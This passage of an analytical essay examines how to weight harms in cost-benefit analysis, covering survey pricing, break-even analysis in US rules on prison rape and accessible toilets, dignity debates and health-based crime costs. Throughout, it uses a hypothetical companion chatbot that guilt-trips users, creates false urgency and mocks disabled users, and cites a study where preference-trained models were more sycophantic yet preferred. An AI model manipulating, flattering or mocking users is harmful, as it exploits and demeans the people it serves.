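Adding up separate prices can also overstate the total. Suppose users asked about each harm separately would pay $4 to stop guilt trips and $4 to stop false urgency, but would pay only $5 to stop both. Adding the separate answers gives $8, which is $3 too much. Economists test such answers for consistency by checking whether the price of one part, plus the price of the other for someone who already has the first, equals the price of the whole. Carson says that many people fail this test even with coffee and pizza, so failing it does not prove that their views about the environment are unusually confused. Economists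 still argue about these tests. Whitehead (2024) defended his criticism of one against researchers who had accused him of a dozen mistakes, and conceded one of the mistakes.

### Refusals and income

*Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* reports that many people refused to put a price on personal data, and that offering to share the profits did not make them more willing. Economists call a refusal a protest answer when the person rejects the question or the idea of paying, rather than placing no value on the good. To identify protest answers and remove them from the analysis, Catalano and colleagues asked students to explain their choices.

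Suppose 60 out of 100 users would pay an average of $5 a month to avoid being mocked, while the other 40 refuse to answer because nobody should have to pay for respect. If the researchers drop the 40, the average is $5. If they count each refusal as zero, it falls to $3. Neither figure measures how strongly the 40 object to being mocked, and they may object the most. Researchers should at least report how many people refused and why, and calculate the average both ways.

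The amount people would pay also depends on what they can afford. In the collider survey, students with higher incomes were more willing to contribute. If a wealthy user would pay $20 to avoid humiliation and a poor user $2, an assessor who used their individual answers would count the wealthy user's humiliation as ten times as bad. Using a single average for everyone avoids this, but richer respondents still influence the average more.

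A low bid does not necessarily mean that someone cares less. After accounting for age, education and attitudes, Zou found that people with lower incomes used slightly more privacy tools, such as the option to delete their chat history. They may have been protecting themselves in ways that cost nothing.

### The gap between paying and accepting

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found an unusually large gap. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. That is a ratio of 16 to 1, whereas studies of other goods often find a ratio of about 2 to 1. For a service with one million users, the monthly value of privacy would be $5 million or $80 million, depending on which of the two amounts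 an assessor used.

Experiments with real choices also show that people's valuations depend on the question asked. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a field experiment in which people valued their privacy very differently depending on whether they considered selling private information or paying to protect it. Their valuations also depended on the order in which they saw the options. In an earlier experiment, Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) found that most participants chose money over privacy even when the sum was very small. When asked hypothetical questions, however, participants demanded far more on average to release their data than they would pay to protect it.

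Critics treat the gap as evidence that people have no stable values. Carson replies that standard economic theory predicts a large gap when people cannot easily buy a substitute for what they would lose. Psychologists also expect a gap because people feel losses more strongly than gains. The gap is about as large in real markets as in surveys. These points make it less suspicious, but an assessor still has to choose between the two figures.

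That choice depends on who has the right to decide. Asking users what they would pay to avoid guilt trips assumes the company is free to manipulate them until they pay it to stop, while asking what they would accept to put up with guilt trips assumes the company must buy their consent. If users have a right not to be manipulated, willingness to accept is the more appropriate measure, and Carson notes that it is also the theoretically correct one for damage from an oil spill. However, income does not limit the answers, so a few people can name enormous sums, which makes the median safer to use than the average.

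Choice experiments have the same problem. *What Is Privacy Worth?* argues that conjoint analysis, the family of methods that includes choice experiments, cannot distinguish what people would pay to protect their data from what they would accept to give it away. Zou's model has a single price coefficient, so it treats an $11.20 discount for allowing human review as equivalent to an $11.20 charge for avoiding it. Winegar and Sunstein's results suggest that many people would not treat the two as equivalent.

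### The dispute between Hausman and Carson

The debate over contingent valuation grew out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. A survey for the state of Alaska estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, mostly because they cared about a place they would never visit. An estimate of lost recreation in the area came to only $4 million. Exxon later held a conference to present research it had sponsored, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable.

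The economist Jerry Hausman edited the conference volume, and Carson led the survey for Alaska and has continued to work for government agencies on damage claims. They took opposite sides in one issue of an economics journal in 2012. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) argued that two decades of research had failed to solve three problems: hypothetical bias, the gap between paying and accepting, and insensitivity to scope. He believes that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers solve these problems, Hausman would give such surveys "zero weight in public decision-making" and leave decisions to the political process or to experts.

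Carson replied that leaving a value out of the calculation usually means treating it as zero, which is almost never right. The following year, *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) also answered Hausman's criticisms, though it described the debate over the method as unsettled.

Carson has the better evidence on well-defined public goods. But his defence covers long, expensive surveys. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages without the maps and photographs, while Zou's whole survey took the median respondent 11 minutes. Most people have also thought less about chatbot guilt trips than about oil spills, so Hausman's charge that respondents invent their answers is more plausible for manipulation. Assessors can also avoid choosing between a survey price and zero by using break-even analysis to work out how large a harm would need to be to change a decision.

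After the Exxon Valdez dispute, the US government asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to examine the method. In 1993, the panel concluded that well-conducted surveys could provide a starting point for assessing damages in court. It recommended yes-or-no questions. For lawsuits, it also wanted careful sampling, in-person interviews by professionals, and a test of whether people asked about a larger harm offer more to prevent it than a separate group asked about a smaller one. Catalano and colleagues still used the panel's guidelines as the standard reference in 2016.

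Carson adds several checks on the results. Fewer people should say yes as the price rises, and a few very high values should not determine the average. The survey should also describe a believable plan and make its effects clear. A survey about a chatbot could meet all these standards, but it would be expensive.

### Harms that people do not notice

Even a well-designed survey has trouble measuring the harm of hidden influence, because people cannot price something they don't notice. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. The imaginary plans stated this clearly, so the $2.97 is what people would pay once they knew. Knowing the company's policy also predicted the use of privacy tools better than a one-point increase in concern on a five-point scale.

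Telling respondents about manipulation removes the ignorance that may have made it work. Their answers can still be useful, since assessors probably want to know what people would think if they understood what was happening, but those answers depend heavily on how the manipulation is described. In the companion-app study, the tactic that kept people talking longest did not put off people who only read about it. Survey respondents shown the same exchange might say they would pay almost nothing to avoid it, yet they might name a high price to avoid almost any message if the survey labeled it "manipulative".

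Researchers could measure how much the description of a harm changes what people would pay to avoid it by giving different descriptions to randomly chosen groups. For example, one group could read a chatbot's reply, another could also learn that the company uses such replies to keep people online, and a third could learn how much longer the replies make people stay. If the amounts varied widely between the groups, the assessor should report the range and not treat any one figure as the severity of the harm.

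### Preferences that the system has shaped

A chatbot may also change what its users want. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which. They then said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. The bidding followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules, but nobody paid.

Participants bid $0.43 a week more for a model trained on their individual preferences than for the original model, and $0.33 more for one trained on everyone's preferences together. On ten-point scales, another language model scored the two trained models about half a point higher than the original for sycophancy, which means flattering and agreeing with users too readily. It also scored them about 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend and seeking an emotional connection.

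These traits do not explain the whole premium. The trained models also gave longer and more specific answers, and specificity was the best predictor of how highly people rated a conversation. But more sycophantic conversations still received higher ratings when Kirk and colleagues controlled for length and the other traits. A survey could therefore show that users would pay to keep flattery that an assessor had classified as a harm.

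Participants had to talk to the models for only two minutes in each round, whereas someone who has relied on a companion chatbot for a year might demand a large payment to give it up. A standard analysis would count that sum as a benefit, so a chatbot would appear more valuable the more dependent it made its users.

One solution is to ask people before they use the system, as Geistfeld's proposal would. New users aren't attached to the chatbot, but they have little idea of what using it is like. Former users who have been away for several months know more, but they probably disliked it more than those who stayed. If current users would pay to keep the guilt trips while new and former users would pay to remove them, the survey results don't show which group is right. The assessor would need a separate reason to trust one group, such as evidence that the chatbot had weakened current users'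 ability to judge.

### When one person's choice affects others

The price someone puts on a product can also depend on who else uses it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers said they would also ask the other participating students at the same university to leave.

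The researchers then asked about a plan to deactivate every participating student's account, including the respondent's own. Students would on average pay $24 for everyone to leave TikTok and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram, rather than demand payment. Many students wished that a product they used did not exist, and their most common reason for using it was fear of missing out. A general dislike of technology companies or phones does not explain the result, since students valued map apps highly when asked the same questions.

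| Question about a four-week break | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Researchers also ask other participants to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

These averages may not apply to students in general. About 70% of the active users in the study were women, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join the bidding. Those who declined may have valued the apps more. On the other hand, many participants doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, and those who thought it more likely favoured it even more.

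Most people talk to a companion chatbot alone, so fear of missing out may have less effect on the price they put on it. An assistant that everyone uses to write job applications is closer to TikTok. An applicant might pay to keep it only because the other applicants have it, and a survey of individual users would count that payment as a benefit.

Manipulation can also harm people who never use the system. If a chatbot misleads a million voters before an election, people who avoided it still live with the result. A choice experiment among subscribers would leave them out, and a subscriber who bought a manipulation-free plan would protect only herself. For this kind of harm, researchers should ask a sample of the whole population what they would pay for a rule that covers everyone, as contingent valuation surveys do for public goods.

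## How government agencies weigh dignity, and the case against pricing it

Surveys work badly for harms that people don't notice or refuse to price, but government agencies still have to make decisions about them. When a regulator requires a shop to enlarge its toilet for wheelchair users, the cost is in dollars and part of the benefit is dignity. US agencies have sometimes put a dollar value on the harm a rule prevents, and have sometimes asked only how much preventing it would have to be worth to justify the rule's cost.

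### What US agencies may consider

Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. In January 2011, President Obama's Executive Order 13563 directed agencies to quantify both as accurately as possible. It also allowed them to consider values that are hard to measure and describe these in words. The order lists equity, fairness, human dignity and the distribution of a rule's effects. Sunstein (2014) notes in *The Limits of Quantification* that some of these terms had long been used in regulatory policy, but that "human dignity" was new. From 2009 to 2012, he ran the White House office that reviews regulations. The Justice Department issued the two rules discussed below during that period, so his defence of their methods is partly a defence of his own office.

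The order does not define dignity or say how much it should count. Posner's *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky* describes the worry that dignity could justify nearly any environmental or safety rule, since pollution puts people in hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures, and car crashes maim people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already argued that a pollution rule would spare people the indignity of a protracted death. Posner writes that little would be left of cost-benefit analysis if agencies routinely reasoned this way.

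The Office of Management and Budget gives more detailed instructions in Circular A-4. The 2003 version tells agencies to use professional judgement about benefits they cannot price. If those benefits are likely to be important, the agency should work out how small their value could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The Biden administration replaced this version in November 2023, and the new one applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023).

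In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to withdraw the new version and bring back the 2003 text, which therefore appears to apply in 2026. No president seems to have revoked Executive Order 13563, so agencies may still consider dignity. But they have less room to act on it, because Trump's order also requires them to repeal ten regulations for each new one and to offset the new one's costs, however large its benefits.

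### Pricing assaults in prison

The Department of Justice's *National Standards to Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012) implemented a law Congress passed in 2003. The department estimated that full nationwide compliance would cost about $6.9 billion over 15 years, or $468.5 million a year, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The department called these figures potentially misleading because the law does not require full nationwide compliance.

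The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) sorted sexual abuse into categories and priced each one. It used two methods for the most serious category. A contingent valuation survey, which had asked people in one region how much they would pay to prevent a rape, gave about $310,000 per adult victim. Legal compensation for victims gave about $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile.

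The department calculated how many assaults the standards would need to prevent for the benefits to equal the costs, rather than predicting how many they would prevent. Posner and Sunstein (2017) report in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the number was 1,671 of about 209,400 cases a year, or 0.8%. Dividing the annual cost by 1,671 gives an average of about $280,000 per case, which is below the survey's $310,000, presumably because the total includes less serious abuse.

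The conclusion would hold even if the prices were far off. If the average were only $140,000, the standards would have to prevent about 3,340 cases, still only 1.6% of the total. The 1% is the weaker part of the argument. Sunstein thinks the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 cases, since the calculation shows only that this number would be enough.

Sunstein also objects to the survey, which asked about rape in general, not rape in prison. When agencies value a reduced risk of death, they use what people would pay to lower their own risk, not what they would pay to save somebody else. But asking prisoners what they would pay would be no better, because most prisoners have little money. He concludes that victim compensation was probably the best option available, although it has all the problems of legal awards.

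The department also considered whether the public might think it less bad to rape a prisoner than someone who had committed no crime, but it refused to lower its figures on that ground. Posner and Sunstein are less sure about this refusal, since an agency that relies on surveys needs a reason to ignore what the surveys might show about context. They accept, however, that a lower figure for prisoners would face constitutional challenges. The refusal is easier to defend if the harm is an injury to dignity, because a weight based on public sympathy would give the least protection to the people the public already regards as beneath respect.

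Even here, nobody priced dignity on its own. The department said that sexual violence offends human dignity but listed dignity among the values that are hard to quantify. The $310,000 and $480,000 figures are prices for an assault, and they include indignity only to the extent that the survey respondents and the courts took it into account.

### Five cents a visit

In 2010, the Justice Department revised its rules on access for disabled people. One change required more space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms. The added space lets a wheelchair user move onto the toilet from the side, which is safer and can often be done without help.

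The department could price the time this would save, but not the safety, the independence or the avoided humiliation. For rooms with outward-opening doors, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by $454 million, or about $32.6 million a year when spread over 54 years. The department expected disabled people to use the new rooms 677 million times a year, so the unpriced benefits would have to be worth just under five cents per use to cover the gap. Rooms with inward-opening doors are rarer and cost more to alter, because the door takes up space. Their gap was about $19.14 million a year for 8.7 million uses, or $2.20 per use.

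Sunstein finds these per-visit figures misleading. Someone who uses a toilet at work twice a day for 300 days makes 600 visits a year. At $2 a visit, that is $1,200 a year, which sounds much less trivial, and at five cents it is $30. Per-visit and annual figures are both valid, but an assessor who reports only the smaller-sounding number makes the decision look easier than it is. The department also calculated that each requirement would break even if the average American valued it at between two and seven cents a year. Sunstein considers the whole population the wrong group to ask, because the people who benefit are mainly those who use the toilets.

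The department did try to estimate the value of avoiding stigma. It used a public transport study in which about 80% of disabled passengers chose a separate dial-a-ride service and 20% chose ordinary transport. It reasoned that some of the 20% might have been avoiding the stigma of a segregated service. Dividing 1 by 0.8 gives 1.25, so the department increased the value of time saved by 25%. For the four requirements with the largest remaining shortfalls, this reduced their combined shortfall from $975 million to $794 million.

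The department left this adjustment out of its main estimate, partly because the evidence was limited. The formula is also hard to defend. If half the passengers had chosen ordinary transport, the formula would have doubled the value of time. But the share of people who avoid a stigma doesn't show how much each of them minds it, and some passengers may just have liked the bus. The method also multiplies time saved, so a change that spared someone humiliation without saving time would be valued at zero.

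### How break-even analysis works

Break-even analysis finds the value that an unpriced benefit would need to have for a measure to justify its cost:

required value per event = cost ÷ events prevented

The agency first subtracts from the cost any other benefits of the measure that it can price. The Justice Department did this for the toilets, using an estimate of the number of events to solve for the value of each one. In the prison rule, it had estimates of the value and solved for the number instead.

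| | Prison rape rule | Toilets, outward door | Toilets, inward door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost left to justify, per year | $468.5 million | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Events per year | 1,671 cases prevented | 677 million uses | 8.7 million uses |
| Required value per event | about $280,000 | just under 5 cents | $2.20 |

The same calculation works for the companion chatbot. Suppose that removing all 12 million guilt trips would cost the company $600,000 a year, mostly in lost subscriptions. Preventing each one would have to be worth at least five cents to justify the cost. Suppose a filter that stops the chatbot from mocking disabled users also costs $600,000 a year. If it stopped all 24,000 mocking replies, preventing each one would have to be worth at least $25, or $50 if the filter caught only half of them.

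An assessor can use the second figure without putting an exact value on the harm of a mocking reply, as long as they are confident it exceeds $25 or $50. The lowest awards for injury to feelings in British tribunals are far higher than that. The first figure is less helpful, even though five cents is a tiny sum, because many users shrug off the guilt trips and some philosophers would give the mildest ones no weight.

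Sunstein defends break-even analysis by noting that people already do it in ordinary life, as when they ask how good a holiday would have to be to justify its price. He thinks it works best when an agency can set a floor or a ceiling. If preventing one assault is certainly worth at least $300,000, and a rule costing $1 million would prevent 20 of them, the agency can proceed without putting a precise price on preventing an assault.

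When there is no floor or ceiling, the agency can compare the harm with one it has already priced. US agencies were using about $9 million for a statistical life, based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, so a nonfatal injury should usually be valued lower. At the low end, the EPA valued an emergency visit for asthma at $430. At five cents each, 8,600 guilt trips would equal one such visit. The comparison gives people something more definite to argue about, though it doesn't settle whether five cents is too much.

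Sunstein applies the method to a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The rule's costs exceeded its priced benefits by roughly $200 million. He suggests that easier parking and driving might be worth at least $30 a car, and in a draft of the article he multiplies this by 60,000 cars to get $180 million. The correct product is $1.8 million, and reaching $180 million would take six million cars. Readers can catch this mistake because the calculation is explicit, but the $30 is harder to check because it rests only on Sunstein's sense of what is reasonable.

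The method is weakest when nobody can say whether the required value is plausible. Suppose a financial regulation costs $5 billion and a financial crisis costs at least $150 billion. The regulation breaks even if it reduces the probability of a crisis by one in 30. Some critics find such a reduction large and speculative. Sunstein accepts that regulators may have no way to judge it, and he concedes that the analysis may then be little more than "a conclusion or a hunch".

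He still thinks it is worth doing, because it shows which assumption the decision depends on and lets others test that assumption later. That is an advantage over an unexplained decision. But knowing that a measure is justified if preventing a guilt trip is worth at least five cents gives a company no reason to believe that it is worth that much. The threshold also depends on the cost of the particular measure. If the cost of removing the guilt trips rose to $6 million, the required value would rise to 50 cents, although the guilt trips would be no more harmful.

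### Counting what the public would pay

Posner and Sunstein want agencies to go beyond thresholds and estimate the value of moral commitments. Suppose John cares about dolphins and suffers when fishing nets kill them. A rule that protects dolphins makes John better off, and the amount he would pay for it is the best available measure of that benefit. An agency that leaves this out treats his loss as zero. On this view, the Justice Department's break-even analysis of the toilets was far better than nothing, but the department should have tried to find out what people would pay.

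Posner and Sunstein's main practical argument is that agencies need some measure of a rule's benefits to decide how strict to make it. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose whether their products contained minerals that finance armed groups in and around Congo. The commission estimated an initial cost of $3 billion to $4 billion and said it could not quantify the benefits. A court upheld the rule, saying that setting dollars against lives saved or rapes prevented would be an "apples-to-bricks comparison". Posner and Sunstein reply that Congress had not said how much companies should spend. Without some measure of the benefits, the commission could not know whether a slightly more effective version would be worth $50 billion, or whether it should settle for a weaker one at $1 billion.

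The proposal needs limits because people would also pay to ban things that are none of their business, such as other people's marriages or religious practices. Posner and Sunstein exclude preferences that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, and they would allow agencies to ignore malicious ones. These limits are sensible, but they come from law and political morality rather than anything a survey could measure, so someone has to decide which preferences count before the survey starts.

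They also admit that the numbers may be unreliable. If the average American said protecting fish in the Atlantic was worth $5 a year, the total would exceed $1 billion. But people might give the same answer about 1,000 other rules, and few households would really spend $5,000 a year on all of them.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would leave out most of the harm. Posner and Sunstein distinguish the wrong done to the dolphins from the distress of people who hear about it, and they use willingness to pay only for the distress. They would exclude someone who would pay on principle but feels no worse when dolphins die. If the public stopped caring about prisoners, its willingness to pay to prevent prison rape would fall to zero, but the assaults would be just as bad. The method can add bystanders' distress to an assessment, but it cannot supply the severity weight for what happens to the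 victim.

### Bayefsky's case for leaving dignity unpriced

In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, Bayefsky argues that agencies should put dollar figures on costs but describe dignity in words. She gives three reasons.

Dignity is hard to separate from other goods. The five-cent figure in the toilet rule covers safety and independence as well as freedom from humiliation, so even a reliable survey showing that people would pay ten cents would not give a price for dignity alone. Life and health are also difficult to isolate, but Bayefsky thinks the problem is worse for dignity because it overlaps so much with liberty and equality.

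She also worries that agencies would reuse a price from one setting in another. This is reasonable, since they already use a single figure for a statistical life across very different risks. A price for avoiding embarrassment in a toilet would be little help in valuing medical privacy or the prevention of prison rape, and even less help in valuing the harm of a chatbot's insults.

Bayefsky's most important reason is that a price misrepresents dignity by giving it the wrong kind of value. She distinguishes this from the complaint that pricing dignity insults people, as it would insult a mother to hear that her child was worth no more than $8 million, and from the complaint that pricing encourages people to treat more of life as something to buy and sell. Her objection applies even if nobody feels insulted and no market develops.

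Instead of pricing an indignity, she would have agencies describe exactly what it consists of and how serious it is in each case. For the toilets, that means explaining who has to ask for help, how often, and with what. For the chatbot, it would mean reporting that 2,000 replies a month mocked users for a disability, what the users had asked for, and whether the company had known. The decision-maker would then judge whether preventing those replies was worth the cost of the filter.

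Such a description is more informative than the word "dignity" or a bare number, and the people affected can dispute it. It also complements a break-even figure, because knowing in detail what happened helps people judge whether $25 is too much to spend on preventing it. But description becomes less useful as the number of harms grows. A developer with 50 kinds of harm to rank could describe each one carefully and still not know which to fix first. Bayefsky accepts that description settles less than a number would, but argues that the number's extra precision is false. Posner calls her article very good but suspects that agencies can price dignity at least sometimes.

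The legal scholar Arden Rowell takes a position between them. People may think of a child's life as beyond price and still spend money to protect it, so their spending can serve as a partial valuation. Rowell objects that when agencies call such a good impossible to monetise, they act as if people would pay nothing for it. Bayefsky replies that refusing to price something is different from pricing it at zero. She is right that the two differ, but a busy official may still overlook whatever is missing from the table of costs and benefits.

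### Price, dignity and kinds of value

The philosophical objection to pricing dignity goes back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Persons have dignity, which means they have no equivalent, so nothing can make up for the loss of a person.

This argument does not rule out every budget for protecting dignity, because no government can spend without limit on accessible toilets. Setting a limit does not put a price on wheelchair users. Similarly, a company that spends $25 to prevent each mocking reply is not offering to insult people for that amount.

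The objection is much stronger against adding harms and benefits together. Suppose an assessor gives each mocking reply a weight of $25, and a playful new style gives a million users one cent's worth of amusement each. The amusement totals $10,000, which would outweigh up to 399 mocking replies. Many people who accept a limited budget for preventing humiliation would reject that calculation, because it lets other people's amusement make up for one person's humiliation. A company can avoid this by setting a limit on mocking replies that no amount of amusement can override, and using dollar values only to choose among ways of meeting that limit.

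Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that goods differ in how we should value them, not only in how much. We use a tool, admire a painting, and respect a person. A survey about payment puts respondents in the role of consumers, when the question may be what they owe each other as citizens. Sunstein's example of someone planning a last holiday with a dying spouse supports her. The person has a limited budget, but explicitly calculating what the holiday would have to be worth would be in tension with loving the spouse.

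Sunstein agrees that people value goods in different ways, but he argues that money is only a tool for making trade-offs and that using it doesn't commit anyone to thinking the goods are alike. Bayefsky would answer that the tool can distort what it measures. Both can be right, because a dollar figure may be good enough for dividing a safety budget even if it doesn't explain well why humiliation is wrong.

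Margaret Jane Radin argues in *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993) that courts can award money for humiliation without putting a price on dignity, because damages can be redress instead of exchange. As redress, the payment acknowledges that the defendant wronged the victim and that the victim's rights matter, without implying that the money equals what the victim lost.

Radin's account weakens the case for using awards as severity weights. If an award of £12,600 acknowledges a harm rather than measuring its value, that harm isn't necessarily ten times as great as one that received £1,260. But redress still has to be in proportion to the wrong, so a court that awards more for a long campaign of harassment than for a single remark is at least ranking them. The awards would then support an ordinal scale more securely than the ratio scale the expected-harm formula needs.

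People can sometimes compare two values even when the values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on one common scale. Almost everyone would agree that a year of daily humiliation is worse than losing a dollar. Closer cases are harder. Suppose a hospital can afford either private changing rooms or shorter waits, and its staff think neither option is better. If the two were equal, adding $100 of benefit to one should make it the better choice. If the staff still think neither is better, even with the added benefit, the options were not equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurability.

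A cautious assessor could respond with a range. If a mocking reply is certainly worse than 50 guilt trips and certainly less bad than 5,000, but can't be placed more precisely, the assessor can still decide every case outside that range. The companion chatbot produces 500 guilt trips for each mocking reply, which is inside the range, so the assessor would have to say that neither kind of message clearly does more harm in total.

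### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

In an experiment published in 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when someone weighs a sacred value against money. Some participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Others read about an administrator who had to choose which of two children to save.

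Participants disapproved of an administrator who thought for a long time about whether to save a boy or save money, even if he then saved the boy. They thought better of him for taking a long time when he had to choose between two children. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one. People seem to object to treating the choice between a child and money as open, as well as to choosing the money.

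These reactions do not show that the trade-off is wrong. The hospital's other needs might include equipment that would save several children, and somebody has to choose among them. Tetlock also found that opposition can soften when the same trade-off is described differently, so outrage is an unreliable guide to the value of what is at stake.

The experiments matter more for how an assessor collects and presents evidence. They help explain why some people refuse to answer surveys about payment, and why officials prefer to leave such trade-offs vague. A company that published a figure of five cents per act of manipulation would probably anger people more than one that made the same decision without writing down a number, even though only the first would give critics something to check.

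### What a decision implies

Defenders of pricing reply that nobody can avoid trade-offs. A government that spends $5 million on a goal instead of $20 million has made one, whether or not it states a value for the goal. Sunstein argues that making such choices openly is better because explicit numbers help officials treat similar cases alike. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), DeLong made a similar case against the political scientist Steven Kelman, who opposed putting dollar values on things without a market. DeLong argued that people can use cost-benefit analysis without being utilitarians, and that counting costs and benefits makes them more likely to achieve whatever they value.

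The reply shows that decisions about dignity have a cost, but not that they measure dignity. Bayefsky points to a moral remainder. In a sale, the price is supposed to be equivalent to the goods, so nothing is left over. But when an agency decides that protecting dignity costs too much, it can still acknowledge that the people it did not protect have lost something that the savings don't make up for.

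Another problem is that a decision to act implies only a minimum value for the benefits. When the Justice Department approved the toilet rule, it implied that safety, independence and freedom from humiliation were together worth at least five cents a visit, but it would have made the same decision if they were worth $50. When an agency decides not to act, we can infer a maximum only if cost was the reason. The agency may instead have turned the measure down because its budget had run out, because the law forbade it, or because the measure was unpopular.

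Separate decisions can therefore imply very different numbers without any disagreement about the harm. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security proposed standards against sexual abuse in immigration detention. The standards would have cost an estimated $8.2 million a year and broken even by preventing 55 incidents. That implies about $149,000 per incident, roughly half the $280,000 in the prison rule. The gap arose because two departments had written separate rules with different costs, not because anyone had decided that detainees' dignity was worth half as much as prisoners'. One calculation also counted incidents while the other counted victims.

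Using such figures as severity weights would also be circular. If a company has always ignored guilt trips, its past decisions imply that preventing them is worth almost nothing, and a weight based on those decisions would justify continuing to ignore them. Implied values are more useful for finding inconsistencies. If the company pays $25 to prevent each reply that mocks a disability but refuses to pay $10 to prevent each equally cruel reply about religion, it owes its users an explanation. The comparison cannot show whether $25 is too high or $10 is too low.

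## Weighing harm in units of health and wellbeing

Assessors can also measure a harm by how much health or happiness it takes away. Health researchers compare deafness with back pain without asking what anyone would pay to avoid either, and the British government has applied their results to the distress of crime victims. The units suit the expected-harm formula because they have a true zero, which means no loss of health.

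### How researchers weight health conditions

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people worldwide lose to diseases and injuries. It gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Economists often combine these weights with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in perfect health. A person who spends a year with a condition weighted 0.1 then loses a tenth of a QALY.

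Joshua Salomon and colleagues (2015) calculated the weights for the study's 2013 edition from surveys of about 60,000 people. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier, without having to give a number or a price.

The researchers turned these choices into distances with a probit model. It assumes that people perceive severity with some random error, so they disagree most about conditions that are similarly severe:

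share who say A is healthier = Φ(severity of B − severity of A)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. If 69% of people say A is healthier, the model places the two conditions half a unit apart, and if 84% say so, one unit apart.

The comparisons don't show where zero is, or how any condition compares with death. To supply those anchors, respondents also chose between two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 rapid deaths, and the other prevented a larger number of cases of a nonfatal lifelong illness. If people think preventing 10,000 cases does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 0.1.

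The weights depend heavily on how the survey describes each condition. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 in the 2010 edition and 0.215 after the researchers rewrote its description. A weight for manipulation would probably be at least as sensitive to wording, since people agree less about what manipulation is.

### Emotional harm in the cost of crime

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses these weights to estimate what crime costs its victims. It once asked victims of non-violent crime how much money would make up for what they had suffered. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, use health measures for every crime instead, because victims may not be able to put an accurate price on long-term emotional effects. The formula for each type of harm is:

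average cost per crime = likelihood of the harm × quality of life lost × duration × £70,000

The last figure is the government's value for one QALY. The likelihoods mostly come from a national survey in which victims report how a crime affected them.

Fraud is a useful example for AI because it harms people through deception and without physical injury:

| Harm | Share of victims | Quality of life lost | Duration | Cost per sufferer | Average per fraud |
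|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 7% | 3.0% | 15 months | £2,620 | £183 |
| Depression | 4% | 14.5% | 2 months | £1,700 | £68 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 8% | 13.3% | 2 months | £1,550 | £124 |
| Total | | | | | £375 |

The published figure is £360, and rounding in the percentages probably explains the difference. Before conversion to money at £70,000 per QALY, the total is about 0.0054 QALYs, or two days of healthy life per fraud. An assessor who only wants to compare harms with each other can use the QALY total.

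Fear has the lowest weight of the three but makes up almost half the total, because Haslam and colleagues assume it lasts more than seven times as long as the others. These durations are the weakest part of the estimate. The two months for depression and anxiety come from a training course for people who help victims. For violence without injury, the assumed durations are 7 months for depression and 19 months for anxiety. The average emotional harm for that crime is £3,850, about ten times the figure for fraud, but it would be only about three times as high if both crimes had the durations used for fraud.

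The method may also exaggerate some of the harm. It gives victims who report depression in the survey the weight for a mild episode of major depressive disorder, although some may mean that they felt low for a few days. But Haslam and colleagues leave out shock because they have no weight or duration for it, and their list of harms doesn't include humiliation.

Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, put the emotional harm at £613 per fraud, compared with an average financial loss of £1,008. They also value a QALY at £70,000, so most of the increase from £360 probably reflects different assumptions about how many victims suffer and for how long. They count only fear, depression and anxiety, and acknowledge that their estimate may miss people who never realise they were defrauded.

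The same formula can compare the companion chatbot's guilt trips with its mocking replies. Suppose one guilt trip in 1,000 causes mild anxiety for two months, with a weight of 0.03, and one mocking reply in ten causes moderate anxiety for two months, with a weight of 0.133. Users then lose 5 QALYs a month to the million guilt trips and about 4.4 to the 2,000 mocking replies. If only one guilt trip in 2,000 caused anxiety, the mocking replies would do more harm. These likelihoods are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by following users and comparing them with people who used a version of the chatbot that didn't guilt-trip or mock them.

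### The Treasury's wellbeing unit

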